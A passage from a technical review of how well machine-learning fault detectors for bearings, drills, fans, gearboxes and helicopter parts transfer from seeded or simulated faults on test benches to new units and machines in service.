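| Inner-ring damage (100) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The majority vote separated healthy from damaged bearings perfectly, and its only errors were outer-ring faults that it labelled as inner-ring faults. These errors matter little to a maintenance crew that will replace the whole bearing. For comparison, a rule that recognised healthy bearings and labelled every damaged one "inner ring" would score 55%.

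With motor current, the support vector machine also recognised all 20 healthy recordings, but it classified four recordings of inner-ring damage as healthy. It identified the correct ring in 114 of the 200 damaged recordings, only slightly better than guessing. Damage is harder to identify from current here because the damaged bearing is outside the motor and affects the current only through small variations in torque along the shaft.

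### What else differed between the two experiments

The perfect separation of healthy from damaged bearings rests on one healthy test bearing, K001, so the true false-alarm rate for new healthy bearings could still be as high as 95%. The evidence on missed faults is better because it comes from ten life-tested bearings. The vote classified none of them as healthy, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

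K002, the only healthy bearing in training, is unusual. When Najah trained a classifier on all the other bearings and tested it on K002, the classifier recognised none of its windows as healthy. With a different pair of healthy bearings, the experiment might have produced false alarms or missed faults.

The experiments also used different numbers of training bearings, seven and nine. Both included three damaged bearings for each ring, so the two extra bearings were healthy. They are unlikely to explain the drop from 98.3% to 75.0%, because all the errors in the experiment with seeded faults were confusions between damage to one ring and damage to the other.

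The mix of classes in the test explains some of the gap. Healthy recordings, which the majority vote always labelled correctly, made up 9% of the test recordings after training on seeded faults and 33% after training on natural ones. If the three classes had counted equally, the vote would have scored 82% instead of 75%, and the gap to 98.3% would have been 17 percentage points instead of 23.

The 98.3% is also in doubt, because Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce it. If typical methods score much lower on new bearings with natural damage, training on seeded faults reduces performance less than the original comparison suggests.

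In a third experiment, Lessmeier and colleagues added three life-tested bearings with damage on both rings and gave each the label of the more heavily damaged ring. The best accuracy fell to 91.3% with vibration and 86.3% with current. Most of the errors were on KB27. Its dents are mainly on the outer ring, but the classifiers usually labelled it as having inner-ring damage. Some of the drop in accuracy comes from using a single label for bearings with damage on both rings.

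### Later tests on the same bearings

Najah repeated the comparison with 178 features computed from half-second windows of vibration and current. Training on seeded faults and testing on natural ones gave a macro-F1 of 0.627 with vibration and 0.547 with current. Training on natural faults and testing on seeded ones gave 0.480 with either signal. Najah suggests that the three tools used to seed faults at Paderborn produced a wider variety of signals than the life tests, which mostly produced fatigue pits.

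As in the 2016 experiment, the classifiers had more trouble locating the damage than detecting it. A support vector machine trained only on seeded faults separated healthy from naturally damaged bearings with 96% accuracy and found 95.7% of the faulty windows. Najah split the data by recording rather than by bearing, so the healthy windows in the test set probably came from bearings that were also in the training set.

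Detection does not always carry over well from seeded faults to natural damage. All three networks that Decker and colleagues trained found more than 99% of the seeded faults in their training data, but on natural damage the fully connected network missed far more faults than the convolutional one. These two networks would have looked almost equal in a bench test on seeded faults alone.

It is not clear how much of the loss comes from the kind of damage and how much from the change of bearing. Najah also left out one bearing at a time and trained on all the others, including those with seeded damage and those with natural damage. With vibration, the macro-F1 was 0.509, lower than the 0.627 for the move from seeded to natural damage. Knap and colleagues found the same order in their benchmark. The tests use different classes and healthy bearings, so these figures can't be subtracted from each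 other, but they suggest that a new bearing is a large part of the difficulty, even when the training data include its kind of damage.

In Najah's results for individual bearings, the kind of damage also mattered, but its size had essentially no effect. When any bearing with a spark-eroded or drilled fault was left out of training, the classifier still labelled more than 94% of its windows correctly. For the three bearings with dents, the figures were 0%, 0% and 16%. Leaving out one dented bearing leaves only two in training, and one of the three has dents on both rings and so belongs to a different class.

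The Paderborn collection has enough bearings for a cleaner experiment. For each ring, a researcher could set aside two bearings with natural damage for testing, then train once on three bearings with seeded faults and once on three others with natural damage. If both runs used the same healthy bearings for training, and the test used different ones, the kind of damage in the training bearings would be the only planned difference between the runs. Lessmeier and colleagues came close to this design, but neither they nor the later studies used it.

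### Training on simulated faults

Some researchers train fault detectors on computed vibration signals instead of damaging bearings to record them. Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025), in *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, modelled the bearing and its support as a single mass on a damped spring that vibrates after each knock. Networks trained only on these signals reached 49% to 60% accuracy on real recordings with four classes, where guessing would give 25%. Networks trained on labelled real recordings reached 86% to 92%.

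Both sets of figures need some correction. The researchers divided the real recordings at random, with ten from each combination of bearing, fault, speed and load. Recordings of the same faulty bearing could therefore be in both training and test data, which would inflate the scores of the networks trained on real data. The team also tuned the simulation with real data, adjusting its mass, stiffness and damping to match a measured outer-ring fault. However, the team deliberately left fault frequencies out of the inputs and gave the networks only four general measures of the vibration, along with speed and load. The networks therefore could not use the knock rate, the part of the signal that a simulation should get right.

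Simulated faults have worked better for the simpler task of telling damaged bearings from healthy ones. Giraudo, Di Maggio and colleagues, in *Development of Bearing Fault Detection Models using Multibody Simulation Training Data*, simulated a large industrial roller bearing with all 38 rollers, at nine speeds from 120 to 980 revolutions per minute. They trained a very small network on the results and tested it on recordings of the same type of bearing, with machined pits 2 mm wide and 0.5 mm deep as the faults. The network flagged 84.5% of the windows from damaged bearings and 8.8% of those from healthy ones. Most of the missed faults were inner-ring pits at low speed, where the rollers strike the pit with little energy.

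The team chose its filter band from the simulated signals alone, so the test data could not influence that choice. But it rescaled the real features with the average and spread of the whole real dataset, 63% of which came from damaged bearings. A plant that starts with recordings of one healthy machine would get a different scale, and the detector's boundary might be in the wrong place.

A simulation can also cover many designs with little effort. *A Generalized Convolutional Neural Network Model Trained on Simulated Data* (2025), from the University of Southampton, took the dimensions of 137 bearings from a manufacturer's catalogue and simulated 400 signals for each of three faults (inner ring, outer ring and ball). The network received 33 values taken at the fault frequencies and related peaks, and a measure of background noise. The paper reports high accuracy on the machined faults from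 Cleveland and successful detection of natural faults in ground tests of a Safran jet engine. Because the training data had no healthy class, the network can identify which part is damaged but cannot recognise a healthy bearing.

*Zero-fault-shot learning for bearing spall type classification by hybrid approach* (2025) reports the strongest result. On six datasets, its method identified the type of spall with at least 98% accuracy, while the best earlier method reached at most 60%. Results from simulated training data vary widely, which suggests that they depend heavily on how a method accounts for the differences between the simulated signals and those from the real machine.

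Machined faults are also an easier test for a simulation than faults that develop in service, because a simulated fault is usually a single pit of fixed size, which resembles a drilled or milled hole more than a patch of dents or a worn raceway. High accuracy on machined pits is therefore good evidence that a simulation reproduces the timing of the knocks, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces damage from service.

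### The case for seeded faults

Seeded faults are still necessary because some damage cannot be produced any other way. The life tests at Paderborn ruined 18 of 108 bearings but damaged no balls, so anyone who wants ball faults in that type of bearing will probably have to make them. Some failures, such as a cracked gear in a helicopter, are too dangerous to wait for.

The experimenter also knows the exact location and size of a seeded fault, so a test can establish the smallest damage a detector will find. Giraudo and colleagues chose 2 mm pits because they are near the lower end of the sizes the manufacturer finds in bearings returned from service. The size of natural damage can only be estimated during the run or measured by taking the bearing apart.

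Seeding also lets researchers record the same bearing healthy and then damaged, so a model can't tell the two states apart by identifying the individual bearing. Schnur, Goodarzi and colleagues did this with three roller bearings in *A Machine Learning Dataset of Artificial Inner Ring Damage* (2025). They chose a type whose inner ring slides out, so they could mill damage into it without harming the other parts. They could also move a bearing between four housings without taking it off its shaft.

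The damaged recordings still come from a different assembly than the healthy ones, because the ring has to come out for milling. Schnur and colleagues trained their workers, used torque wrenches with preset values and photographed each configuration. The workers still made mistakes, such as an off-centre coupling or an upside-down sensor, which the team labelled in the data. Even the healthy recordings tended to cluster by housing and, to some degree, by bearing. The team repeated the assembly in three runs for each state, which reduces these effects.

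Schnur and colleagues also warn that models trained on their data will have limited sensitivity to early damage, worsening damage and damage in several parts at once. Detecting early damage matters most for planning a repair because it gives the crew the most time. In the Paderborn experiment with natural training data, the majority vote made its few vibration errors on bearings in the smallest damage class, with patches no longer than 2 mm.

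Because seeded faults differ from natural ones, Vieira and colleagues left Paderborn's 12 tool-damaged bearings out of their experiments. This makes the test more realistic but shrinks an already small training set. Seeded faults might still be useful for training if the test bearings all have natural damage. Najah trained models on both kinds, but the thesis does not compare them with models trained on natural faults alone under the same test, so we can't tell from its results whether the seeded faults helped.

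### What life tests leave out

Accelerated life tests produce damage with realistic edges and roughness, but researchers often decide where it will start. For *Data-driven vibration-based bearing fault diagnosis using non-steady-state training data* (2020), Pichler, Ooijevaar and colleagues pressed a dent 0.23 mm wide into the inner raceway with a hardness tester before the run, to make the failure more repeatable. They then raised the load from 1.5 to 9 kilonewtons for periods of up to 20 minutes. By the usual rule that a ball bearing's life falls with the cube of the load, this sixfold increase shortens it by a factor of about 216. The bearing failed in less than a day, and further runs all produced similar fatigue damage on the inner ring. Baggeröhr and colleagues also used a run in which damage grew from a small seeded defect, on the outer ring.

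Overload speeds up fatigue much more than it does other kinds of bearing failure. Rust depends on moisture and time, and electrical erosion depends on current passing through the bearing. Neither is likely to develop much on a rig that wears out a bearing in 15 hours with thin oil. This may be why the damage at Paderborn was almost all fatigue pits and dents, and a larger life test of the same kind would mostly add more of these.

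Life-test damage can be as closely tied to a reassembly as a drilled hole. The Paderborn team grew the damage in one rig and mounted each bearing in another to record it. Pichler and colleagues likewise moved two worn bearings from their life-test rig into a gearbox and recorded them there, alongside two healthy bearings and one with a dent. Recording a bearing in the rig where it fails avoids this problem. Pichler and colleagues did this in their life test, with 30 recordings at the normal load. But each such run supplies only one unit, so a study with many units needs many runs.

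The healthy bearings in these collections also differ from those in a plant. Paderborn's six were nearly new when the team recorded them. A healthy bearing in service may have run for years and have aged grease and slightly worn raceways, and a detector trained only on new bearings could mistake this ageing for damage.

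## Controlled trials on several units of one design

The direct way to measure how much a detector's score depends on the machine is to run several machines of one design under the same conditions, put the same faults into each, and test the detector on machines left out of its training data. This is expensive because the laboratory has to buy all the machines and rebuild each one for every fault, so ten faults in eight machines mean 80 rebuilds. Every trial described here saves money in some way, most often by imitating the extra machines.

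### One rock drill at eight settings

The PHM Society, a professional body for fault diagnosis and failure prediction, built its 2022 data challenge around a hydraulic rock drill, in which oil pressure drives a piston against a steel rod to break rock. *A Dataset for Fault Classification in Rock Drills*, by Jakobsson, Frisk and colleagues, describes the recordings. Three sensors measured pressure 50,000 times a second while the drill ran in a test cell. The team recorded the drill without a fault and then with each of ten changes, including missing seals, a damaged accumulator (a pressure reservoir) and a worn valve. Two of the ten, a longer and a thicker drill rod, are changes of equipment rather than faults. Contestants had to name the drill's condition during each impact recorded from an "individual" that was absent from the training data.

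The data cover eight such units and about 54,000 impacts. Units 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 supplied labelled training data, unit 3 was used for practice scoring, and units 7 and 8 were used for final scoring.

All eight units are the same drill, run at different settings. Pressure waves run back and forth in the oil, so a harmless change such as a different hose length alters the signal considerably, and Jakobsson and colleagues expected drills in the field to differ in this way. Physically changing the set-up for every combination would have taken too many rebuilds, so they varied two control parameters of the test cell instead. One automated run of about 140 seconds took the drill through all eight settings. They believe that tight manufacturing tolerances make the differences between identical drills minor, but they had no recordings from a large number of drills to check this. They disclose that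 they used a single drill, but some later work omits that caveat. Minami, Suer and colleagues, for example, write of six individual drills in *Novel Ensemble Domain Adaptation Methodology for Enhanced Multi-class Fault Diagnosis*.

A new individual in this challenge is therefore closer to a new operating condition than to a new machine. For most of the classes, the team took the drill apart, changed a part, put it back together and recorded all eight settings in one run, so the same single assembly appears in both the training and the test data. A network could do well on individuals 7 and 8 by recognising a particular rebuild, much as it could recognise bearing KA04 at a new load. These data cannot show how much that helped, because no fault has two rebuilds. Ten more rebuilds without any change of parts would have shown it, but would have roughly doubled the work.

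Scores still varied a lot between settings. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Data-Driven and Signal-Processing-Based Methods for Fault Diagnosis* (2023), Oh, Yoo and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on the first six individuals. It correctly labelled 98.8% of the impacts from individual 7 but only 86.1% of those from individual 8. If the organisers had held back only one of the two, the error rate would have been about 1% or 14%, depending on which they chose, and the test could not have shown how much the rate varies between units.

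Minami and colleagues found a similar range with a conventional classifier. When they left out each of the five training individuals in turn, accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 95.8%, and accuracy on the sixth individual was 93.2%. They report that pressure patterns differ more between individuals with the same fault than between faults in the same individual. Many of the errors were confusions between an oversized opening in the damper circuit and low flow into that circuit, which are faults in the same part of the drill.

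The strongest entries closed most of the gap by adjusting their networks with unlabelled recordings from the test individuals. *Domain Adaptation based Fault Diagnosis under Variable Operating Conditions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) came second in the challenge with 99.77% on individuals 7 and 8, and the full method of Oh and colleagues reached 100% on both. This is harder to do in a mine, because the unlabelled test recordings included all ten changes, while the owner of a new drill would have recordings of a healthy machine only. The organisers also supplied fault-free reference recordings from each individual, which an owner could collect.

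Choices other than adaptation also affected the scores. On the practice individual, Kim and colleagues lost 2.7 percentage points when they gave the network only the middle of each impact instead of all three phases of the piston's motion, and about half a point when they removed either of their two adaptation steps. Minami and colleagues raised their score on the sixth individual from 93.2% to 99.3% by adding small networks for the pairs of classes that the first model confused, and they got the same score whether or not those networks used adaptation. *Feature Design, Selection, and Model Optimization for Fault Classification* reports 99.04% from fixed wavelet filters and two networks that vote.

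### Four simulated spacecraft

The society's 2023 Asia-Pacific challenge used simulated data instead of hardware. Tominaga, Daimon and colleagues simulated the fuel pipes of a spacecraft for the Japanese space agency JAXA, as described in *Dataset Generation Based on 1D-CAE Modeling for Fault Diagnostics*. Four valves open for 100 milliseconds and close for 300, three times, and each sudden change sends pressure waves through the pipes. Contestants received pressure readings from seven points, taken 1,000 times a second. They had to detect valves that opened only partly, estimate how far those valves opened, and locate air bubbles in the pipes. The test data also included types of anomaly absent from the training data.

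The four craft share one design and differ by one millisecond, or a single reading at that sampling rate, in how long certain valves stay open. The simulation also gave every valve a random variation of 0.05 milliseconds.

| Craft | Valves that do not stay open for 100 ms | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 59 | 23 |
| 2 | Valve 1: 101 ms | 59 | 0 |
| 3 | Valve 1: 101 ms, valve 4: 99 ms | 59 | 0 |
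| 4 | Valve 2: 101 ms | 0 | 23 |

Craft 4 turned out not to be harder, although the organisers had expected it to be and gave double points for its answers. The top five teams scored between 97.26% and 100%, and the winners, Minami and Lee (*PHM for Spacecraft Propulsion Systems*), made no mistakes on either craft.

Minami and Lee noticed that every simulation starts from the same state and that the craft behave identically until the valves first close. Any two normal recordings match exactly for the first 0.1 seconds, even if they come from different craft, and then diverge. Minami and Lee used only this window, as did the third-placed team, Kato, Kato and Tanaka, in *Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Propulsion System using Time Series Classification*. A classifier that uses only this window cannot distinguish craft 4 from the craft in the training data, so a perfect score on craft 4 is not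 evidence that it transfers to a new unit.

Looking for a part of the signal that does not vary between units is sensible, and engineers do the same when they rely on a bearing's knock rate. But the knock rate is fixed by geometry, whereas the first 0.1 seconds are identical here because the signals were simulated. Real craft would have leftover pressure waves, sensor noise and different temperatures, so this part of the signal would vary between them.

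In 2024 Minami, Ji and Lee tested what happens without that window, in a paper with the same main title as the winning entry. They used only the second and third openings to estimate how far the faulty valves opened. A model based on the pressure drop just after opening still scored 96%, while a model that compared whole waveforms with those in the training data fell from 89% to 48%. The pressure drop depends directly on how much fluid passes the valve, which probably explains why the first model held up. The test had only ten faulty valves, five of them on craft 4, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the models is large. It had hardly shown in the final ranking, where the teams behind the two approaches finished within one percentage point of each other.

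Other features of the contest also inflated the scores. Kato and colleagues adjusted their estimates by up to 2% according to the daily leaderboard, which amounts to tuning on the test data. They also found that all six cases they classed as unknown anomalies began at a pressure of 3 megapascals instead of the usual 2, although none of the three anomalies that Tominaga and colleagues describe involves a higher supply pressure.

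### Several machines of each type, recorded by microphone

The yearly DCASE challenge, a competition in recognising sounds, has included machine monitoring since 2020. Entrants receive only recordings of normal operation and must score how abnormal each test clip sounds. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (Koizumi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2020) covers six types of machine: toy cars, toy conveyors, valves, pumps, fans and slide rails. There were six or seven individual machines of each type, so this looks like the trial on several units that the drills did not provide.

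It falls short in two ways. The organisers supplied about 1,000 normal clips from every machine, including those in the final test, so no machine was new to the detectors. The machines of a type were also not copies of each other. The toys come from Koizumi, Saito and colleagues (2019), *ToyADMOS*, in which the cars combine two kinds of motor with two kinds of bearing and the conveyors come in three sizes. *MIMII Dataset (2019)*, the source of the other four types, notes that individual machines may be different product models. The machines in the successor datasets also differ. The five toy cars of *ToyADMOS2 (2021)* have different chassis, and each of the six subsets per machine type in *MIMII DUE (2021)* corresponds roughly to one product. The ToyADMOS team suggested using its machines to study individual differences, but it trained and tested its own benchmark on one machine of each kind,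 where AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

Several of the best teams in 2020 trained a network to recognise which machine a clip came from. If the network does not recognise a clip from fan 3 as fan 3, the clip gets a high anomaly score. The other machines' normal sounds stand in for faults, so no faults have to be recorded. The method needs machines that sound different, so exact copies of one design would be the worst case. Koizumi and colleagues suspected that too much similarity was why several teams did badly on the toy conveyors. The 2020 winners added a second detector that did not depend on telling machines apart. Identifying machines remained popular, and *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2 (2021)* lists features learned that way as one of two approaches among the top five teams.

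Networks can identify a machine from its sound quite reliably. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, pooled the test clips of all machines in five DCASE datasets and withheld which machine each clip came from. Networks trained to distinguish machines scored 89% to 93% at identifying them, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect identification 100%. Withholding the identities reduced these networks' detection performance above chance by only 2% to 3%, compared with about 20% for separate models for each machine. Most of the machines in these pools are of different types, so they are easier to tell apart than two identical pumps.

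Since 2023 the challenge has had only one set of recordings per machine type, and the types in the final test are absent from the development data. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) points out that entrants can therefore no longer tune a detector on machines of the same type. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, justify this setup by noting that a customer may own a single machine of a new kind and have no faulty recordings of it. The setup is a fair test of building a detector for a new kind of machine, but it does not allow comparison between units.

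Detecting faults in a new condition, such as a different speed or background noise, is also hard, even when the detector was trained on recordings of the same machine. The organisers provide 990 normal clips in one condition and ten in another. In the 2026 development data, the simpler mode of their reference detector had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.76 for the first condition and between 0.38 and 0.69 for the second, depending on the machine type.

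For five of the seven development types in 2026, Nishida and colleagues measured how sound travels from the machine's position to each microphone (the transfer function) and applied the result to earlier recordings, instead of recording a machine in the room. The same technique could vary the sound path for one machine's recordings while the fault stays the same.

### Seven fans: the split between and within units

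Koizumi and colleagues reported their 2020 results separately for each machine, which allows a calculation that few bench papers permit. Their reference detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sounds and gives a high anomaly score to sounds it reproduces badly. They trained a separate one for each machine, ten times with different random starting values. The table gives the AUROC for the seven fans in points out of 100.

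| Fan | Average of ten trainings | Standard deviation over the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 73.9 | 0.5 |

The seven fans' averages have a mean of 73.1 and a standard deviation of 11.6 points (variance 135.3). Within a fan, the variance between trainings averages 0.65, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Because each fan's average is a mean of ten trainings, the variance of the averages includes a tenth of that 0.65. Subtracting it leaves 135.2 for the differences between fans. In the variance model used earlier for bearings, the within-unit correlation is then 135.2 / (135.2 + 0.65), or 99.5%.

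That figure is too high because all ten trainings used the same test clips, and other clips from the same fan would have given a somewhat different AUROC. With 100 normal and 100 abnormal clips, the smallest number the organisers used, and an AUROC of 73, the standard error is about 3.5 points if the clips are independent. Moving the corresponding variance, about 12.6, from between fans to within fans lowers the correlation to about 90%. Remounting the microphone or recording on another day would add more variation within each fan, but the data include neither. The fans may also be different models with different kinds of damage, which would raise the share of variance between fans. For true copies, 90% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

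Training the detector a hundred times instead of ten would hardly narrow a prediction for an eighth fan, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only seven fans. If fans' scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the eighth fan's score is 73 plus or minus 30 points, which runs from worse than chance to perfect. In the contest itself, the reference detector averaged 66 on the fans entrants could use to develop their systems (0, 2, 4 and 6) and 17 points higher, 83, on the fans the organisers then used for testing (1, 3 and 5).

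Each autoencoder was trained on normal sounds from the same fan it was tested on, so the spread does not come from moving a model between machines. Some fans, with their particular faults, are harder to monitor than others, even with a detector fitted to each machine.

### Real copies without faults

Engineers who monitor bridges, aircraft and wind turbines also pool data from similar structures, which they call population-based structural health monitoring. Some of this work uses real copies of one design, such as the helicopter blades and the Isuzu Rodeos described earlier, but neither of those studies included any damage.

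Healthy copies are still useful because they show how large a change has to be before it stands out. Suppose one natural frequency varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2%, which is plausible given the carbon-fibre tubes mentioned earlier, and a crack lowers it by 1%. An engineer who compares a new unit with the population and accepts false alarms on 5% of healthy units would catch only about 13% of such cracks. If the engineer had one earlier healthy measurement of the same unit, and repeated measurements scattered by 0.2%, comparing the unit with its own earlier measurement would catch about 97% at the same false-alarm rate.

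A unit's own baseline is an advantage only if nothing else changes. The polyethylene-fibre beam mentioned earlier lost about 0.17% of its first natural frequency for each degree of warming. In a structure like that, a day 6 °C warmer than the baseline would look the same as the crack. Recording the temperature helps, but the engineer needs baseline measurements across the range of temperatures, which means measuring for a season or using a climate chamber.

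### One machine over several years

Ageing gradually raises the same difficulty, because a detector that works on a new motor has to keep working after years of wear. Hardly any bench data cover such a period. *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring* (Medapati, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, is an exception. It uses recordings collected from 2022 to 2025 on a single test bed of the motor manufacturer ABB, at 57 speeds of up to 1,500 revolutions per minute.

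Medapati trained each model on all speeds but one and tested it on the remaining speed. A convolutional network separated healthy from damaged bearings with 99.81% accuracy, and with 98.47% accuracy when it also had to distinguish light from heavy damage. An autoencoder trained only on healthy recordings detected 92.89% of the faults and raised false alarms on 5.25% of healthy cases. At one reading an hour, that rate would produce more than one false alarm a day for each healthy motor.

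The split holds out speeds, not motors or years. If the 57 speeds are evenly spaced, they are only about 26 revolutions per minute apart, so the training data always include speeds close to the held-out one. The thesis presents its results as stable over the years, but training on 2022 data and testing on 2025 data would test that more directly. That test would still cover only one motor, and others may age differently.

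The evidence on assembly is similarly limited. The reassembly tests by Tumer and Huff and by Schnur and colleagues each used only three bearings, and the rock-drill team changed a part at nearly every rebuild.

### How many copies a trial would need

The final test used two of the eight rock-drill individuals, which would have been a small sample even if the eight had been real drills. A detector that fails on neither of two randomly chosen drills could, at 95% confidence, still fail on up to 78% of all drills of that design. If it failed on none of seven randomly chosen fans, the limit would be 35% of all fans of that design.

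Copies that a laboratory buys in one order would not be a random sample either. They probably come from one production batch, with the same castings and bearing supplier, so they will differ less than machines built five years apart. The spacecraft are an extreme case, since a single program generated all four and their designers decided in advance how they would differ.

A trial would cost less if it didn't put every fault into every machine. A manufacturer with 20 pumps could record all of them healthy, rebuild each one without changing anything and record it again, and then give each pump one of ten faults, so that every fault occurs in two pumps. That takes 40 rebuilds instead of 200. Every pump would be recorded both healthy and faulty, comparing the two healthy recordings would show the effect of assembly, and one pump with each fault could be kept out of training. The faults would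 still be seeded, with all the differences from natural damage found in the Paderborn bearings.

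## Models trained on a bench and tried on machines at work

A trial on 20 pumps would still take place in a laboratory. To test a detector at work, researchers need recordings from machines in service, and someone must then open those machines to find out what was wrong with them. Some studies aimed at industrial use have neither the recordings nor the inspections.

### Workshop noise added on a computer

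Iunusova and Archenti (2025), in *Lab-to-Field Generalization Gap*, trained a detector to recognise rotor unbalance, in which the rotor's mass is off-centre. The recordings come from a public Fraunhofer collection, made in a laboratory on one small electric motor with weights fixed at four levels of unbalance. They tested the detector under what they call emulated workshop conditions by adding artificial noise to the test recordings (broadband noise, a 50 Hz hum, random spikes, or all three). The study includes no machine in service and therefore no field labels.

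The added noise changes only W in the earlier formula for a recording, Y = H × F + W. The transfer function H is the same in training and testing because the motor, bearing block and sensor are the same. The researchers also cut out stretches when the motor ran unsteadily, including up to 63 seconds at the start of a recording, a second on either side of each speed change, and some unexplained jumps in speed. A machine in a workshop would produce many such stretches.

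The noise levels were chosen in preliminary tests to keep accuracy between about 50% and 95% when all three kinds of noise were present. The fall in accuracy therefore depends on these settings and is not an estimate of how much accuracy a detector would lose in a real workshop.

One detector was an ordinary support vector machine. The other used the same classifier after an adaptation step that maps the training and test recordings into a shared set of features, where they look more alike. With strong noise, adaptation raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in some cases. The ordinary detector found most of the unbalanced rotors but also raised alarms on balanced ones. The adapted detector rarely raised a false alarm but missed mild unbalance. With little data, it recognised only about 10% of the cases at the third of the four levels of unbalance.

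As in the rock-drill challenge, the adaptation step used unlabelled test recordings that included faults. Here, half of the recordings contained faults, so the gain might be smaller in a workshop where most machines are healthy.

### From one bench to two others

A detector that needs no data from the new machine would avoid this difficulty. Kiakojouri, Lu and colleagues built one at the University of Southampton, with co-authors from the bearing manufacturer Schaeffler and from GE Aviation, and describe it in *A generalised machine learning model based on multi-nomial logistic regression*. Their program calculates the fault frequencies from the bearing's dimensions and looks in the envelope spectrum for the highest peak within 4% of each one. It then finds the peaks at multiples of that peak's frequency and the smaller peaks on either side. A logistic regression model turns the heights of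 these peaks into a probability for each fault location.

The team trained the model on 937 recordings from a rig that imitates conditions in an aircraft engine, with seeded pits 0.4 mm across and speeds of up to 14,000 revolutions per minute. It then tested the model, without retraining, on recordings from Case Western Reserve and from the Society for Machinery Failure Prevention Technology (MFPT). For comparison, the team trained a second model on general statistics of the signal, such as its strength and spikiness. The last column gives the score for always answering "outer ring".

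| Test recordings | Fault frequencies | General statistics | Always "outer ring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve (268) | 82.8% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| MFPT (60) | 100% | 68.3% | 65.0% |

The model based on general statistics had reached 98.7% on its training data, but on the new benches it did barely better than always giving the same answer, or worse. The model based on fault frequencies carried over to bearings of another size, at other speeds, on other machines. This is good evidence that the knock rate transfers between designs.

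However, the model did well only on recordings that established signal analysis could already diagnose. Kiakojouri and colleagues report 100% accuracy on the 167 Case Western Reserve recordings that Robert Randall and others had earlier classed as diagnosable by such analysis. On the other 101, the model was right 55 times (54%), fewer than the 59 it would have got right by always answering "ball". The data also contain no recordings of healthy bearings, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms.

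Both test sets come from benches with seeded faults, not from machines in service. Tests of the later Southampton network described above came closer to service conditions because they included natural faults in ground runs of a jet engine.

### A wind-turbine gearbox diagnosed blind

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) had two identical gearboxes for a 750-kilowatt wind turbine. One stayed on NREL's dynamometer, a test bench on which a large motor takes the place of the wind. The other went into a turbine at a nearby wind plant, where it lost its oil twice, which damaged its gears and bearings. NREL then brought the damaged gearbox to the bench.

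*Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study* (Sheng, 2012) describes how NREL then put the damaged gearbox back on the dynamometer, recorded it with 12 accelerometers, and sent the recordings to 16 partners, seven universities and nine from the private sector. The partners knew the gearbox's design but not its damage, and had two months to submit a diagnosis. A rebuild shop took the gearbox apart, which showed NREL the actual damage.

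After seeing the shop's list of 12 items, the partners agreed that vibration analysis should be able to detect seven of them. The best partner found five of the seven, and most partners had more missed faults than false alarms. The score is somewhat generous because the partners helped choose the seven after seeing the list. The seven exclude, for example, abrasion in the bearings of the low-speed shaft, which a turbine owner would presumably want to know about.

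The damage included scuffed gear teeth, overheated bearings, dents from debris, harm done during assembly, and fretting corrosion, which develops where surfaces in contact make tiny movements against each other. A detector trained only on drilled pits would have had no examples of most of these.

The exercise tested diagnosis more than learning. NREL supplied no labelled examples, and the methods described in the report rely mainly on signal processing, so there are no scores to compare before and after adaptation. The partners' task was harder than a turbine owner's in that they began without any recordings of the gearbox in good condition, though NREL later shared healthy spectra at their request. It was easier in that the gearbox ran at fixed nominal speeds and at no more than half its rated power, a limit NREL set to avoid destroying it.

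NREL's *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Vibration Analysis Benchmarking Datasets* provides recordings of a healthy and a damaged gearbox of this design. The laboratory released them because it had seen very few attempts to validate commercial monitoring systems for wind turbines. The recordings are useful for testing a finished method but make a poor training set, because there is only one gearbox for each label.

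### Helicopter bearings on a stand and in the fleet

The US Army has compared seeded faults on test stands with what its engineers found in bearings from the fleet. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) covers two types of bearing in one helicopter model. The hanger bearings support the shaft that drives the tail rotor, and the swashplate bearing is part of the mechanism that passes the pilot's commands to the main rotor blades.

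More than 98% of these helicopters carry a unit that calculates condition indicators, such as the vibration energy in a chosen frequency band, and compares them with Yellow and Red limits. To confirm an alert, the Army takes the part to a laboratory, opens it, and grades its condition from Green (fully functional) through Yellow to Red (replace immediately).

Between 2009 and 2011, the laboratory opened eight hanger bearings that the system had flagged. Seven were Green and one was Yellow. It also opened 14 suspect swashplate bearings between 2007 and 2011 and graded three Red, seven Yellow and four Green. On the same helicopters, the same monitoring system was therefore right about 10 of 14 swashplate bearings and 1 of 8 hanger bearings. These counts are too small to give precise rates. They also leave out bearings that the system did not flag, so they cannot show how many faults it missed.

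The Army wanted more damaged bearings without waiting for the fleet to supply them. The Army Research Laboratory damaged hanger bearings or starved them of grease, and the University of South Carolina ran them on a stand built from real tail-rotor parts. The table lists the 11 bearings that Army engineers graded afterwards.

| Treatment of the hanger bearing | Hours on the university's stand | Indicator readings | Grade |
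|---|---|---|---|
| Grease seal cut (3 bearings) | 494 to 717 | Never above a limit | Green |
| Little grease, then heat | 1,501 | One indicator above Yellow | Green |
| Little grease | 1,501 | Above Yellow 6 times and Red 3 times in 3,223 readings | Green |
| Little grease, salt water and heat | 1,501 | One indicator slightly above Yellow | Green |
| Fine sand | 302 | Above Yellow 63 times in 2,298 readings | Green |
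| Machined pit, 0.8 mm across, and heat | 899 | Never above a limit | Green |
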